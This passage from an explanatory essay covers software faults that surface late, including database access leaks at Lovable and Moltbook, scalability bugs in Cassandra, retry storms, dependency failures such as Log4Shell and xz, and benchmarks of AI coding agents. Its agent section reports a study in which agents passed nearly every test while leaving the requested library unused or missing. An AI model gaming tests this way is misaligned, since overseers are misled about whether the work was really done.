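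In April 2025 Lovable added a security scan. According to Palmer, it checked whether a table had a rule but not whether the rule was right, so a rule letting everyone read everything would have passed. In May Palmer returned to the first site and found that its rules restricted signed-in visitors but not anonymous ones, who could add a record marked as paid without paying. Palmer's technical advisory, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), recommends testing more directly, by trying to read private data as a stranger and as another user and confirming that the database refuses.

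According to the advisory, the schema also matters, because a row-level rule allows or denies access to a whole row. If one table holds both public usernames and private payment details, a rule that lets strangers see the usernames also exposes the payment details. The simplest fix is to split the table, so a developer who combined the two in the first week may later need a migration to close the leak.

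### Who is responsible for the missing rules

NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the US government's public record of the vulnerability, classifies it as incorrect authorization. The record also notes that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

That defence is weak for a product sold to people with no technical training. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, reports that Lovable told users a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". The company also acknowledged that a badly configured database could expose data, and suggested a human security review for sensitive information. A customer who doesn't know what a row-level rule is can hardly judge whether they need a review.

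Alex Stamos, the security chief at the firm SentinelOne, told Albergotti that the risk came from the design. In a safer design, the application decides what a user may see and fetches it, instead of letting the user search the database. Stamos thought it was possible to let users connect directly to a database safely, but that the odds of getting it right were "extremely low". Palmer's scan can't confirm those odds, because nobody knows how many of the other 1,475 projects stored anything private. The safer design can also take a lot of computing power. When Stamos ran security at Facebook, working out which data each user could see took more computing power than anything else.

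The same gap appeared at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founder said that AI had written all of the code. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company Wiz browsed the site and found within minutes that its Supabase database had no row-level rules. Anyone could read 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained keys for unrelated services.

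Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026, and the Moltbook team finished the repair less than three hours later, at 01:00. The repair took four rounds. The first protected three tables, and the second protected four more. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit posts, and after the team blocked that, Wiz found more exposed tables. Because access was allowed by default, the team had to find and close each opening separately.

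### When nobody has settled what to refuse

A year after Palmer's report, Lovable had a leak on its own platform. Customers could mark a project as public, which originally let other users read its source code and the owner's conversation with the AI model. Many customers thought "public" meant only that people could visit the finished app, so Lovable removed the wider access during 2025. In February 2026 a change to its servers accidentally restored that access. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) says that from 3 February to 20 April any user with a project's link could potentially read the project's code and conversation.

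Outside researchers began reporting the leak on 22 February through HackerOne, a company that sorts such reports for Lovable. HackerOne's staff closed the reports because the documentation Lovable had given them still described the access as intended. A researcher went public on 20 April, 57 days after the first valid report, and Lovable fixed the fault within two hours.

A test checking that strangers could not read a public project's conversation would have failed on the day of the February change. The same test would have been wrong in Lovable's first months, because in 2024 the server was right to return the conversation. By 2026 the same reply was a leak, and a tester could only have known that from an up-to-date statement of the rules.

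The security firm Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026). About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data. Axios confirmed several of the exposures, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Red Access's researchers said some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting.

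The toolmakers replied that a public app is not in itself a flaw, and Base44 said the owners of two of the listed apps had made them public on purpose. They are right that 380,000 is not a count of leaks. But a hospital worker who never opened the settings page did not choose to publish patients' complaints, and an outsider can't tell that app from one made public on purpose.

### Vulnerabilities that build up over several changes

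Many vulnerabilities develop over several changes. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni et al., 2022) traced 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 open-source projects back to the commits that contributed to them. The study used a variant of the SZZ algorithm that can also trace fixes that only add lines, by examining the surrounding code. Each vulnerability had a mean of 4.71 contributing commits and a median of two. For the 61% with more than one, the first and last contributing commits were just over four years apart on average.

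The average is probably too high. When the researchers checked a sample of 376 links between commits and vulnerabilities by hand, 68% were right. If that share holds throughout, the average falls to about 3.2, although any commits the method missed would raise it again. A few extreme cases also inflate the average, so the median is a better guide to the typical case. For example, one repair overhauled the security of more than 40 files, and the method traced it back to 205 commits.

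Reviewers usually look at one change at a time, which makes this kind of fault hard to see. Suppose one of the web shop's developers writes an internal page that returns any order by its number. Only staff can reach it, so it needs no check on who owns the order, and the reviewer rightly approves it. Three years later another developer opens the page to couriers, with one line of configuration, to give them quicker access. The second reviewer sees that couriers can now look up their deliveries, as intended, but not that any courier can also read every other order in the shop.

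The fault is in the combination of the two changes, so reading either one more closely would not have helped much. To see the fault, the second reviewer would have had to open a three-year-old file that was not part of the change. A permanent test in which one courier requests another's order would have caught it, because the test suite runs against the whole program after every change.

Iannone and colleagues found that about 70% of the commits that contributed to vulnerabilities involved maintenance, such as fixing bugs or reorganising code, and that 84% came more than a year after the project began. They did not compare these commits with harmless ones, and work on established projects is largely maintenance, so the figures don't show that maintenance is especially dangerous. Only 0.07% of all refactoring commits contributed to a vulnerability.

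Half of the vulnerabilities survived for at least 511 days after the last contribution. Developers changed the affected files a median of nine times in that period. The typical repair added ten lines and removed four in a single file, and most often it added a check on data from outside. The study covers flaws in how developers wrote the code, so it excludes design decisions like Lovable's choice to let browsers query the database directly.

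### Who notices first

The 511 days end with the repair, but somebody outside the project may have known about the fault long before then. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied the records of a group that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits, programs that take advantage of them. The records covered more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, those with no published repair, from 2002 to 2016. More than half were still publicly unknown when the records ended.

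The vulnerabilities the group found took an average of 6.9 years to become public. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter took more than nine and a half years. The group needed a median of only 22 days to write a working exploit, but the software's developers might have no sign of trouble for years.

The feedback delay therefore depends on who has to find the flaw. For this group, it lasted from when the faulty code was written until the group discovered the vulnerability. For everyone else, it lasted almost seven years longer on average. Ablon and Bogart also describe developers who removed vulnerabilities while rewriting code for other reasons and never learned that the code had been unsafe.

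In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's vulnerabilities. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset is small and may be unusual, and that public disclosure is an imperfect proxy for secret rediscovery. The 5.7% does not count cases where a rival group found the same flaw and kept quiet.

The 6.9-year figure also applies to flaws that took expert skill to find and exploit. A missing access rule on a popular website is much easier to find. At Moltbook, another researcher discovered the open database independently of Wiz while the site was still new. A similar database behind an obscure club's membership page might stay open for years because nobody is interested in it.

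### Scoring agents' code for function and security

A coding agent that stops when its tests pass can miss the same kind of flaw as the web shop's developers, unless the tests include requests the program should refuse. Some benchmarks measure the effect by scoring each program separately on whether it works and whether it is secure.

*BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on writing backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Even the leading models rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure.

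In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on larger existing programs. Their benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 requests for new features in open-source projects, and they tried 12 combinations of agent and model. When SWE-Agent used Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure, so at most about a fifth of the working solutions were safe to use. Adding hints about possible vulnerabilities to the request did not solve the problem.

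Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, features for which human programmers had originally committed vulnerable code. The result therefore does not show that agents are less careful than people, and the failure rate on everyday tasks is probably lower. Claude 4 Sonnet is also several generations old, and the figures for newer models may be quite different. Still, the gap of 45 percentage points between working and secure solutions shows how little a passing functional test can reveal about security. A developer who accepted every working solution would have seen a 57% success rate and had no reason to suspect that most of those solutions were insecure.

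### Old vulnerabilities that AI found in 2026

AI models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities in existing code. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe placing a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asking the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible vulnerability, ran the program to test for it, and repeated this as needed. To avoid finding the same vulnerability hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those an earlier pass had rated most likely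 to contain vulnerabilities. Another copy then screened out trivial reports.

The oldest fault had been in OpenBSD, which is known for its security, for 27 years. It was in code added in 1998 to manage network connections, and it let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and turned up several dozen other faults.

A second fault was in FFmpeg, software that many large services use to process video. It began in 2003, when two related numbers in the code were given different storage sizes. Ordinary videos never came near the limit of the smaller one. In 2010 a developer reorganised the code, which turned the mismatch into a vulnerability that a specially made video could trigger. Reviewers missed it for the next 16 years, as did fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random files to see if it crashes. As in many of the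 cases that Iannone and colleagues traced, an old weakness became dangerous only after a later change.

The model uncovered many faults that had long gone unnoticed, but when Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Human experts were checking reports before passing them on, so that maintainers would not be overwhelmed. Anthropic limited access to the model because attackers could use it to search the same code. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favour defenders eventually, but think attackers could have the advantage at first.

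### Coding faults and design flaws

Most of the previously unknown bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory-safety faults, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. These are coding faults rather than poor design decisions. The researchers focused on them partly because critical software is mostly written in languages that permit them, and partly because the team knew the field well.

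Another reason was that memory faults are easy to confirm. A standard tool detects the forbidden memory access as the program runs, so a model can check immediately whether a suspected bug is real. All 112 such bugs that an earlier Anthropic model reported in the Firefox browser were real. The rule against writing outside a program's own memory is the same for every program, so nobody has to write it down for each one.

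No such tool exists for the web shop's orders. If a model requests another customer's order and receives it, the server has behaved normally by every general standard. Recognizing the flaw requires knowing that orders are private. A model could often guess this, since the page shows customers only their own orders, and a strong model reading the shop's code would quite likely spot the missing check. It is harder to guess who should have access to a club's membership list or a Lovable project marked "public", because reasonable owners want different things.

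Giving each copy of the model one file to examine also suits coding faults better than design faults. A design decision, such as letting browsers query a database directly, may be spread over browser code, database rules and a hosting company's settings. This limit comes from the search method, which could be changed. Anthropic's account emphasizes memory faults, but that is also weak evidence about what the model can do, because the team chose targets it could verify.

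Some design flaws were already quick to find without AI. Palmer was able to check 1,645 Lovable projects in one day with a simple script because they shared a design, so one test worked on all of them. This method doesn't work for a flaw specific to one company's software.

AI has therefore probably shortened the delay much more for coding faults than for design flaws so far. The difference could narrow where developers specify who must be denied access to what. An agent could try all 110 of the web shop's forbidden combinations before each release, at little cost, and report any that succeeded. But developers would have to maintain the list as they do the code. HackerOne's staff received accurate reports of Lovable's leak but closed them because the document they relied on was out of date. An agent checking against that document would have had the same reason to let the leak pass.

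## Scaling: failures that appear only at size

The web shop gives the same reply to a request for another customer's order whether the database holds ten orders or ten million. The reply can take much longer with ten million, but a test on a nearly empty database won't show the difference.

### How a design fixes the growth of work

Suppose the shop's order page loads a customer's entire order history but displays only the ten latest orders. If each order takes a tenth of a millisecond to load, a customer with ten orders waits one millisecond and a wholesaler with 50,000 waits five seconds. Fetching only the ten latest orders would take about the same time for both.

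When a program compares every item with every other, the work grows faster than the number of items. A nightly search for duplicates that compares every pair of orders makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 orders and 50 million for 10,000. A computer ten times as fast can search only about three times as many orders in the same time.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in the scheduling program Cal.com. A function that calculated free appointment times used nested loops and took about six seconds to process hundreds of date ranges. The coding agent Devin replaced the inner loop with a faster lookup, which cut the time to about 70 milliseconds.

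Developers can often spot such growth early by timing an operation at two sizes. If twice as many orders take four times as long, the work grows with the square of the number of orders. If they take eight times as long, it grows with the cube. This test works well for a single function but is less reliable for a system of many machines, which may show no symptoms until it passes some size and becomes unstable.

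### Cassandra bug 6127

Cassandra is a database that spreads its data over many machines, or nodes. Each node owns certain ranges of keys and keeps a table of which node owns what. Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues (2017), in *Scalability Bugs*, describe a fault, number 6127 in Cassandra's bug list, that appears when someone starts a cluster of several hundred nodes from scratch. It unfolds as follows:

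1. Every second, each node sends its peers a message with its current view of the cluster, including a version number for each node.
2. The receiving node compares this view with its own and updates its table. In a new cluster there are many changes to process, and the work grows with the cube of the number of nodes.
3. In a large cluster, messages arrive faster than a node can process them, so they queue.
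4. The node keeps sending out its own view, which is now out of date. It may still report version 1 of a node that has already reached version 9.
5. Other nodes receive no fresh news of that node and declare it dead, although it is healthy.
6. The delayed news arrives, they mark the node as alive again, and the cycle repeats.

While nodes wrongly count as dead, users cannot reach some of the data.

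Suppose that the time to process a message grows with the cube of the number of nodes, and that it is 1 millisecond with 10 nodes. It is then 1 second with 100 nodes and 125 seconds with 500. If each node receives one message a second, a node in a 50-node test cluster spends an eighth of its time processing them, and the cluster looks healthy. At 100 nodes, processing takes up all of a node's time. At 200 nodes, each message takes 8 seconds, so after a minute a node has received 60 messages and finished seven. These invented figures are harsher than the real ones, since Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues measured processing times between 0.001 and 4 seconds, but the sudden change from keeping up to falling far behind is realistic.

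The cubic growth was hard to see in the code. The nested loops were spread across about ten functions and more than 1,000 lines, and part of the path ran only when a cluster started from nothing. Cassandra's developers had picked this way of exchanging messages because its published design scales well. But the analysis of that design left out the time needed to process a message, and the developers had since used the messages for additional purposes, such as announcing changes of ownership.

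The same symptom had already appeared three times. Removing a node from a cluster of over 200 had triggered a calculation that grew roughly with the cube of the cluster's size, and the developers reduced that to roughly the square. Soon afterwards they divided each machine into many virtual nodes, such as 256, which multiplied the calculation's input size, so they had to redesign it. About a year later they let the calculation run alongside message processing, but it held a lock that message processing needed. In two of the three failures, a later change had undone a fix that was good enough when the developers made it.

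### Fifty-five bugs from large deployments

A scalability bug is a defect whose symptoms appear only when the system or its data is large. In *ScaleCheck*, Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues (2019) collected 55 of these bugs from seven distributed systems, all reported from deployments of 100 to 1,900 nodes. Loops over collections that grow with the system caused 52 of the bugs. In 26 of those, the loop read from or wrote to disk, in 15 it did heavy calculation, and in 11 it involved a lock that held up other work.

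Only 12 of the 52 faults were in ordinary reads and writes. The other 40 were in maintenance operations such as starting a cluster, removing nodes or rebalancing data. Users read and write data all day, so a fault there tends to show up as the system grows. A fault in a maintenance operation can stay hidden for years after the system has become large enough to trigger it, until someone runs the operation.

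Developers took about a month on average to fix these bugs after they were reported. That figure excludes the time the bugs had already been in the code. Developers spent much of the month getting access to enough machines. Those assigned to bug 6127 had no 500-node cluster like the customer's. According to a Hadoop developer whom Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues quote, a thousand-node test cluster costs thousands of dollars an hour, and one run is rarely enough to find a bug's cause and check the fix.

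### Emulating 512 machines on one computer

ScaleCheck, a tool by Stuardo and colleagues, starts by looking for loops that may do more work as a cluster grows. It grows a small cluster one node at a time to about 30, records the size of each list and table in memory after each step, and marks those that keep growing. This shows which collections grow even though the cluster is too small to fail. The tool then searches the code for loops over the marked collections and works out how deeply they are nested. It found 131 such loops in Cassandra and 92 in HDFS, a file system that spreads files over many machines. Many of these loops do no harm, so the tool ranks them and leaves developers to write the tests.

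The next problem is running hundreds of nodes on one computer. When each node ran as a separate program, the computer could handle only about 50 before delays distorted the results. Putting all the nodes in one program with shared queues raised the limit to about 130 in some Cassandra tests. Beyond that, the nodes competed for the processor. Bug 6127 caused live nodes to be declared dead about 2,000 times in a real cluster of 256 nodes but 21,000 times on the single computer, because each node also had to wait for the processor.

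ScaleCheck emulates a large cluster on one computer by replacing the heavy calculation with a pause. It performs the calculation in full during one slow run and records the inputs, outputs and duration each time. In later runs, a node that reaches the calculation sleeps for the recorded time and then receives the recorded output. Sleeping uses almost no processor time, so hundreds of nodes can do it at once. A 16-core computer could emulate 512 nodes this way, and the number of times live nodes were wrongly declared dead came close to the number in a real cluster. For bug 6127, the recording took two hours and each replay took 15 minutes.

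ScaleCheck reproduced ten known bugs and exposed four new ones. One of the new bugs was in Cassandra, where removing one node from a 512-node cluster made nodes wrongly declare others dead almost 100,000 times. The developers advised adding or removing nodes one at a time, two minutes apart, which takes more than three hours for 100 nodes. The other three new bugs were in HDFS. One could make the whole file system unresponsive for over 40 seconds, and the HDFS developers had already spent four weeks hunting for it after it affected a customer.

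Stuardo and colleagues had tested only 44% of the suspicious loops in Cassandra and 69% of those in HDFS, because writing the tests by hand takes time. Their tool emulates growth in the number of machines but not in stored data or traffic, which most small companies encounter first.

### Why most failures need only three machines

An earlier study, *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), suggests that tests need far fewer machines. It examined 198 serious failures that users had reported in five distributed systems, including Cassandra and HDFS. Three nodes or fewer were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, and a unit test, which checks a small piece of code, could reproduce 77%. The only failure that required large scale was a hang in the in-memory database Redis, caused by more than 1,024 simultaneous connections.

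Yuan and colleagues sampled at random from 17,216 reports, whereas Stuardo and colleagues searched for bugs that needed a large cluster and found 48 in the systems that both studies cover. If that list were complete, a sample like Yuan's would contain about half a scalability bug on average. The list is certainly incomplete, since few reports use the term, but finding only one in the sample would be consistent with even several times as many bugs. Scalability bugs are therefore a small share of reported failures, though they can be serious.

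In Yuan's sample, 77% of the failures needed more than one event, such as a write followed by a restart, usually in a particular order. Three machines would have been enough to reproduce them, but nobody had tried the right sequence. For bug 6127, even a developer who knew the exact sequence would have needed hundreds of machines, at least until tools like ScaleCheck existed.

Some failures that need a large size in production may be easy to reproduce in a small test. The database HBase splits a table only when the table grows past a threshold, but Yuan and colleagues point out that a test can start the split directly. Similarly, a test can set a key counter just below its limit to check what happens when a column runs out of numbers. Size is harder to fake when it causes the failure directly, for example by slowing a calculation. A developer could time Cassandra's calculation on an invented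 table of 500 nodes and find that it is slow, but the timing would not show whether the delay disrupts the rest of the system. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues note that one of the earlier Cassandra bugs would have caused no wider trouble if the slow calculation had not held a lock that blocked the messages.

### Overload that continues after its cause has gone

Some systems stay overloaded after traffic returns to normal. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework for these "metastable" failures, based on years of running large systems. Such a failure needs a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, and a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded once the trigger has passed.

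The feedback loop usually comes from retries. A program that gets no reply within a time limit sends its request again, which is sensible if the message was lost. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a system that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. After a brief overload, replies take longer than the time limit, so every request is sent twice. The system then receives 560 requests a second and stays too slow to reply in time, which causes more retries.

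In this simple case, cutting traffic back to the usual 280 requests a second does not help. With one retry for each request, the total falls below the capacity of 300 only if users send fewer than 150. The retry rule was therefore safe while the service was small and became a latent defect when traffic passed half of capacity, although nobody had changed the code. Limiting retries to a tenth of all requests would still leave 308 a second, slightly above capacity. Limiting them to a twentieth would leave 294, and the system would slowly recover.

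An ordinary load test can miss this because the system passes at a steady 280 requests a second. To catch it, the test has to push traffic above 300, bring it back to 280 and check whether response times recover.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) searched public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. According to a summary in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, retries contributed to more than half of them, and at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. The EC2 collapse of October 2025 followed a similar course.

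Engineers can look for the danger before launch. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which combinations of queue size, traffic, processing speed and retry rule make a retry storm possible. Both approaches depend on an accurate description of the service, and Cassandra's history shows how far code can drift from its design.

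### Whether coding agents choose designs that scale

Small test inputs make it hard to tell a design that scales from one that does not. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, give the example of a function that checks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. One version tries every group of three, while a better one only goes through the pairs. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, which makes 20 groups of three or 15 pairs. A list of 6,000 numbers would make about 36 billion groups of three but only about 18 million pairs.

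Le and colleagues ran two solutions to each of 1,538 programming tasks, an ordinary one and a supposedly faster one, 30 times each on the supplied tests. The supposedly faster version was measurably faster in only 6% of tasks. They read the code for 308 of the remaining tasks and found real improvements in 209 that the tests were too small to reveal.

They then compared solutions by AI models with the ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was measurably faster on 10% of the tasks with the original tests and on about 45% with larger inputs. The model had often chosen a more efficient design even though this made little difference on the original tests, presumably because it had learned the standard methods in training. However, the comparison did not count how often the model was slower, and many of the ordinary solutions were not especially good. The review *Beyond Passing Tests*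 (2026) cites a benchmark in six programming languages in which models' solutions were consistently less efficient than those of human experts.

An agent that writes its own tests may also make them too small. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) examines tests that a model wrote for a programming contest problem. The model included very large prices, but its lists never had more than 5 items, while another method produced lists of 100,000. The model had to supply the correct answer along with each input, so it kept to cases it could work out reliably. An agent building the web shop has the same reason to test with three orders.

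A model can also write the right design but fail to connect it to the rest of the program. gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (2026) describes an AI-written version of the database SQLite. The model had written an index, which finds a row in a few steps, but the part of the program that plans searches did not recognise an ordinary "id" column as the key, so every lookup by id read the whole table. For 100 lookups in a table of 100 rows, that meant 10,000 comparisons instead of about 700 steps with the index. In a table of a million rows, a single lookup would need up to a million comparisons instead of about 20. Reading the whole table still returns the right row, so a test of correctness passes.

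These studies do not show whether small tests cause agents to choose worse designs, because none of them varied the tests while a model was writing its code. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) varied whether two agents had access to a set of 222 tests while building a reusable software library, but it did not measure speed. With the tests, the agents scored almost perfectly in nearly every run, but they often put the working code in a demonstration page and left the library unused or missing. If agents treat whatever the tests do not score as optional, efficiency on large inputs is likely to suffer too.

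Agents do better when they are asked for speed and can measure it. But Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-fficiency* that agents achieved on average less than 0.23 times the speed-up that experts had on the same real programs. *PerfAgent* (2026) gave agents repeated feedback from a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. On a subset of SWE-fficiency's tasks, the average speed-up rose from 2.7 times after the first attempt to 3.9 times after the third.

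Qi and colleagues found that only 11% of 1,262 performance fixes by agents in everyday projects included a performance test or benchmark. They re-ran 30 fixes that maintainers had accepted. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine had no significant benefit or made the program slower. Human developers may be no more careful. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,130 performance changes by agents with 1,130 by humans and found that the two groups reported checking their results about equally often.

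Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, describes a company that used an AI agent to build the first version of a program for sending marketing messages. Many of that version's defects surfaced only under production load and with real data. In one incident, a step that selected customers loaded the whole audience into memory at once, and the servers repeatedly ran out of memory and stopped. Claude Code identified the cause, but the immediate fix was to raise the memory limit from two gigabytes to four.

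In another incident, messages went out too slowly when many campaigns were finishing at once. The agent proposed six explanations, and measurements ruled out all of them. The cause was a setting that limited one clean-up task to five items per pass, which had been enough until then. The agent could read the setting in the project's files but could not see live measurements showing that the task had reached its limit. The team raised the limit to eight.

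Neither repair changed how the work grows. The company had grown from about 330,000 customers to 587,000 in four months. If audiences and their memory use grow at the same rate, the extra two gigabytes will last about five months. When Pinto's observations ended, the team had not yet released a version that loads customers in small batches.

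## Dependencies: failures that arrive from outside software

When a program runs out of memory because of code its team wrote, the team can rewrite the step responsible. Most programs also contain a lot of code that the team did not write and has never read.

Suppose the web shop's developers want to send invoices as PDF files. They add a package that creates PDFs, call one of its functions and check that an invoice looks right. The package manager automatically downloads the other packages this one requires, and the packages those require, so the shop now depends on all of them. It also depends on their maintainers to keep publishing and repairing them. Each upgrade brings in whatever code the maintainers have written since the last one.

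The invoice test checks only how today's version handles one order. It doesn't check the license, which may change in future releases. In March 2024 the company behind the database Redis changed the software's license so that cloud companies could no longer offer new versions as a service without paying the company, and no program's tests failed as a result.

### Log4Shell: a flaw that went unnoticed for eight years

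Log4j is a Java logging library. In July 2013 a user proposed a feature that would let the library fetch values from a directory service, and the project released the feature that September in a test version of Log4j 2. Log4j also followed lookup instructions in the messages it logged. Those messages often contain text from strangers, such as a name typed into a login form. An attacker who got the right text into a log could therefore make the server fetch and run the attacker's code.

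A security team at Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw privately on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. The project released a fix the next day and three more versions that month to fix related flaws. The feedback delay was more than eight years. Fetching values and expanding messages both worked as intended, and a test that logged an ordinary name would have passed throughout that time.

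### left-pad: a package that disappeared

On 22 March 2016 the developer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 packages from npm, the JavaScript package registry, after npm gave the name of one of them to the company Kik. One of the removed packages was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the front of a piece of text. Babel, a popular tool for converting JavaScript, depended on left-pad through another package. Hundreds of installations began failing every minute.

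Within ten minutes another developer published an identical replacement as version 1.0.0, but installations kept failing because some packages required exactly version 0.0.3, which npm restored about two and a half hours after the trouble began. Websites already running were unaffected. A week later npm restricted the removal of packages that others might be using.

### xz: a maintainer who turned hostile

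Nearly every Linux system includes xz, a set of tools for compressing files. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years.

- **October 2021:** Someone using the name Jia Tan sends the project a first, harmless patch.
- **April to June 2022:** People with almost no other public history complain about slow progress and press Collin to share control. Collin replies that xz is an unpaid hobby project and that Jia Tan may take a larger role.
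- **March 2023:** Jia Tan, who can by now change the code directly, publishes a release.
- **24 February 2024:** Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0, which contains a hidden back door.
- **29 March 2024:** Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, makes the back door public after investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

The malicious release was public for 34 days and reached mainly the test and fast-moving editions of Linux. The back door was added in February 2024, so no earlier test could have found it, and ordinary tests of xz still passed afterwards because it compressed files correctly. Freund found the back door by measuring the speed of a different program.

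### Ingress NGINX: a project without enough maintainers

Ingress NGINX directs internet traffic to programs running on the container system Kubernetes. On 11 November 2025 the Kubernetes project announced that it would retire the software and provide no more releases or security fixes after March 2026. For years only one or two people had developed it, in their spare time.

Existing installations of Ingress NGINX would keep working, so their tests would pass on the day support ended, but a vulnerability found the following month would have no official fix. Users had about four months to move to other software. The announcement also mentioned an old design decision to let users insert their own configuration commands, which had once seemed a helpful option but was now considered a serious security flaw.

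### How long known vulnerabilities persist

A program that depends on a vulnerable package stays exposed until someone discovers the flaw, the package's maintainers release a fix, and then everyone who uses the package installs it. Almost all of Log4Shell's eight years of exposure passed before anyone discovered the flaw.

Several studies measure how long vulnerabilities wait for a repair. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) searched public code for commits that mention an entry in the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Projects took a median of 34 days to deal with a vulnerability, and 20% had not done so after 150 days. The study excluded cases that took more than a year, so the usual wait is probably longer. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (Yang-Smith, 2025) examined 3,362 vulnerabilities in Java libraries from Maven Central. When a vulnerability became public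 before it was repaired, maintainers took 151 days to respond if its severity was low and 78 days if it was critical.

*The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) gives a much larger figure, an average of about 1,700 days. That count starts with the first release containing the flaw, so it includes both the time taken to discover the flaw and the time taken to repair it. The average is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that most repairs came within about 150 days, because if half did, the other half would have to average almost nine years.

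The wait for users to install the repair depends on how far they are from the flawed package. In *Out of Sight, Still at Risk*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025) followed 2,676 vulnerabilities through more than 132,000 Maven projects. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which gives the share of projects still vulnerable at time t as

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d<sub>i</sub>/n<sub>i</sub>),

where d<sub>i</sub> is the number of projects repaired at time t<sub>i</sub>, n<sub>i</sub> is the number still vulnerable just before it, and the product covers every repair date up to t. If 20 of 100 projects are repaired on day 30 and 40 of the remaining 80 on day 65, the share still vulnerable is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

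The table counts days from the publication of a vulnerability. Level 0 is the flawed package, level 1 contains the packages that use it directly, and so on.

| Level | Half repaired | Three quarters repaired | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 175 | 215 |
| 1 | 140 | 450 | 429 |
| 3 | 355 | 971 | 792 |
| 5 | 676 | 1,541 | 1,145 |
| 10 | 1,822 | 2,673 | 2,075 |

Each level adds about six months. Przymus and colleagues explain this as a queue, since a package often cannot pass on a fix until the package below it has. They also measured the time from each package's last vulnerable release to its next, clean one. Those waits average 59 to 146 days and add up to 915 days from level 0 to level 10, less than half of the 2,075-day mean. The rest probably includes time when maintainers kept publishing releases that still used the vulnerable version.

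These estimates stop when a package has a clean release. The web shop's developers still have to install it, and many developers are slow to do so. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) cites an industry report in which the median dependency of a running service was 278 days behind its latest major version.

Indirect dependencies also spread flaws widely. In a sample of about four million Maven releases, Ul Haq and colleagues found that 1% contained a known vulnerability in their own code, and another 46.8% had one only through their dependencies. The 46.8% is an upper limit on the share actually at risk, because a program may never run the vulnerable part of a package. For example, the PDF package might include a flawed image reader, but the shop's invoices contain only text.

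### Which packages coding agents choose

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from the AIDev collection, written by five coding agents. The agents mostly used familiar packages, such as React for web pages and pytest for Python tests, but they used 3,988 different outside packages in all. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency, often a tool for testing or development.

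The 1.3% may be too low. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* and found about 24,000 dependencies added by agents, while Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Singla and colleagues covered more languages and about a quarter more pull requests, but that seems too little to explain a tenfold difference.

Agents add packages much more freely when they start a project from scratch. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 small programming tasks in each of four languages. Claude Code added outside packages to about 92% of the tasks that needed only the language's built-in library. The instructions always asked for a file listing the dependencies, which may have encouraged the agents to include some.

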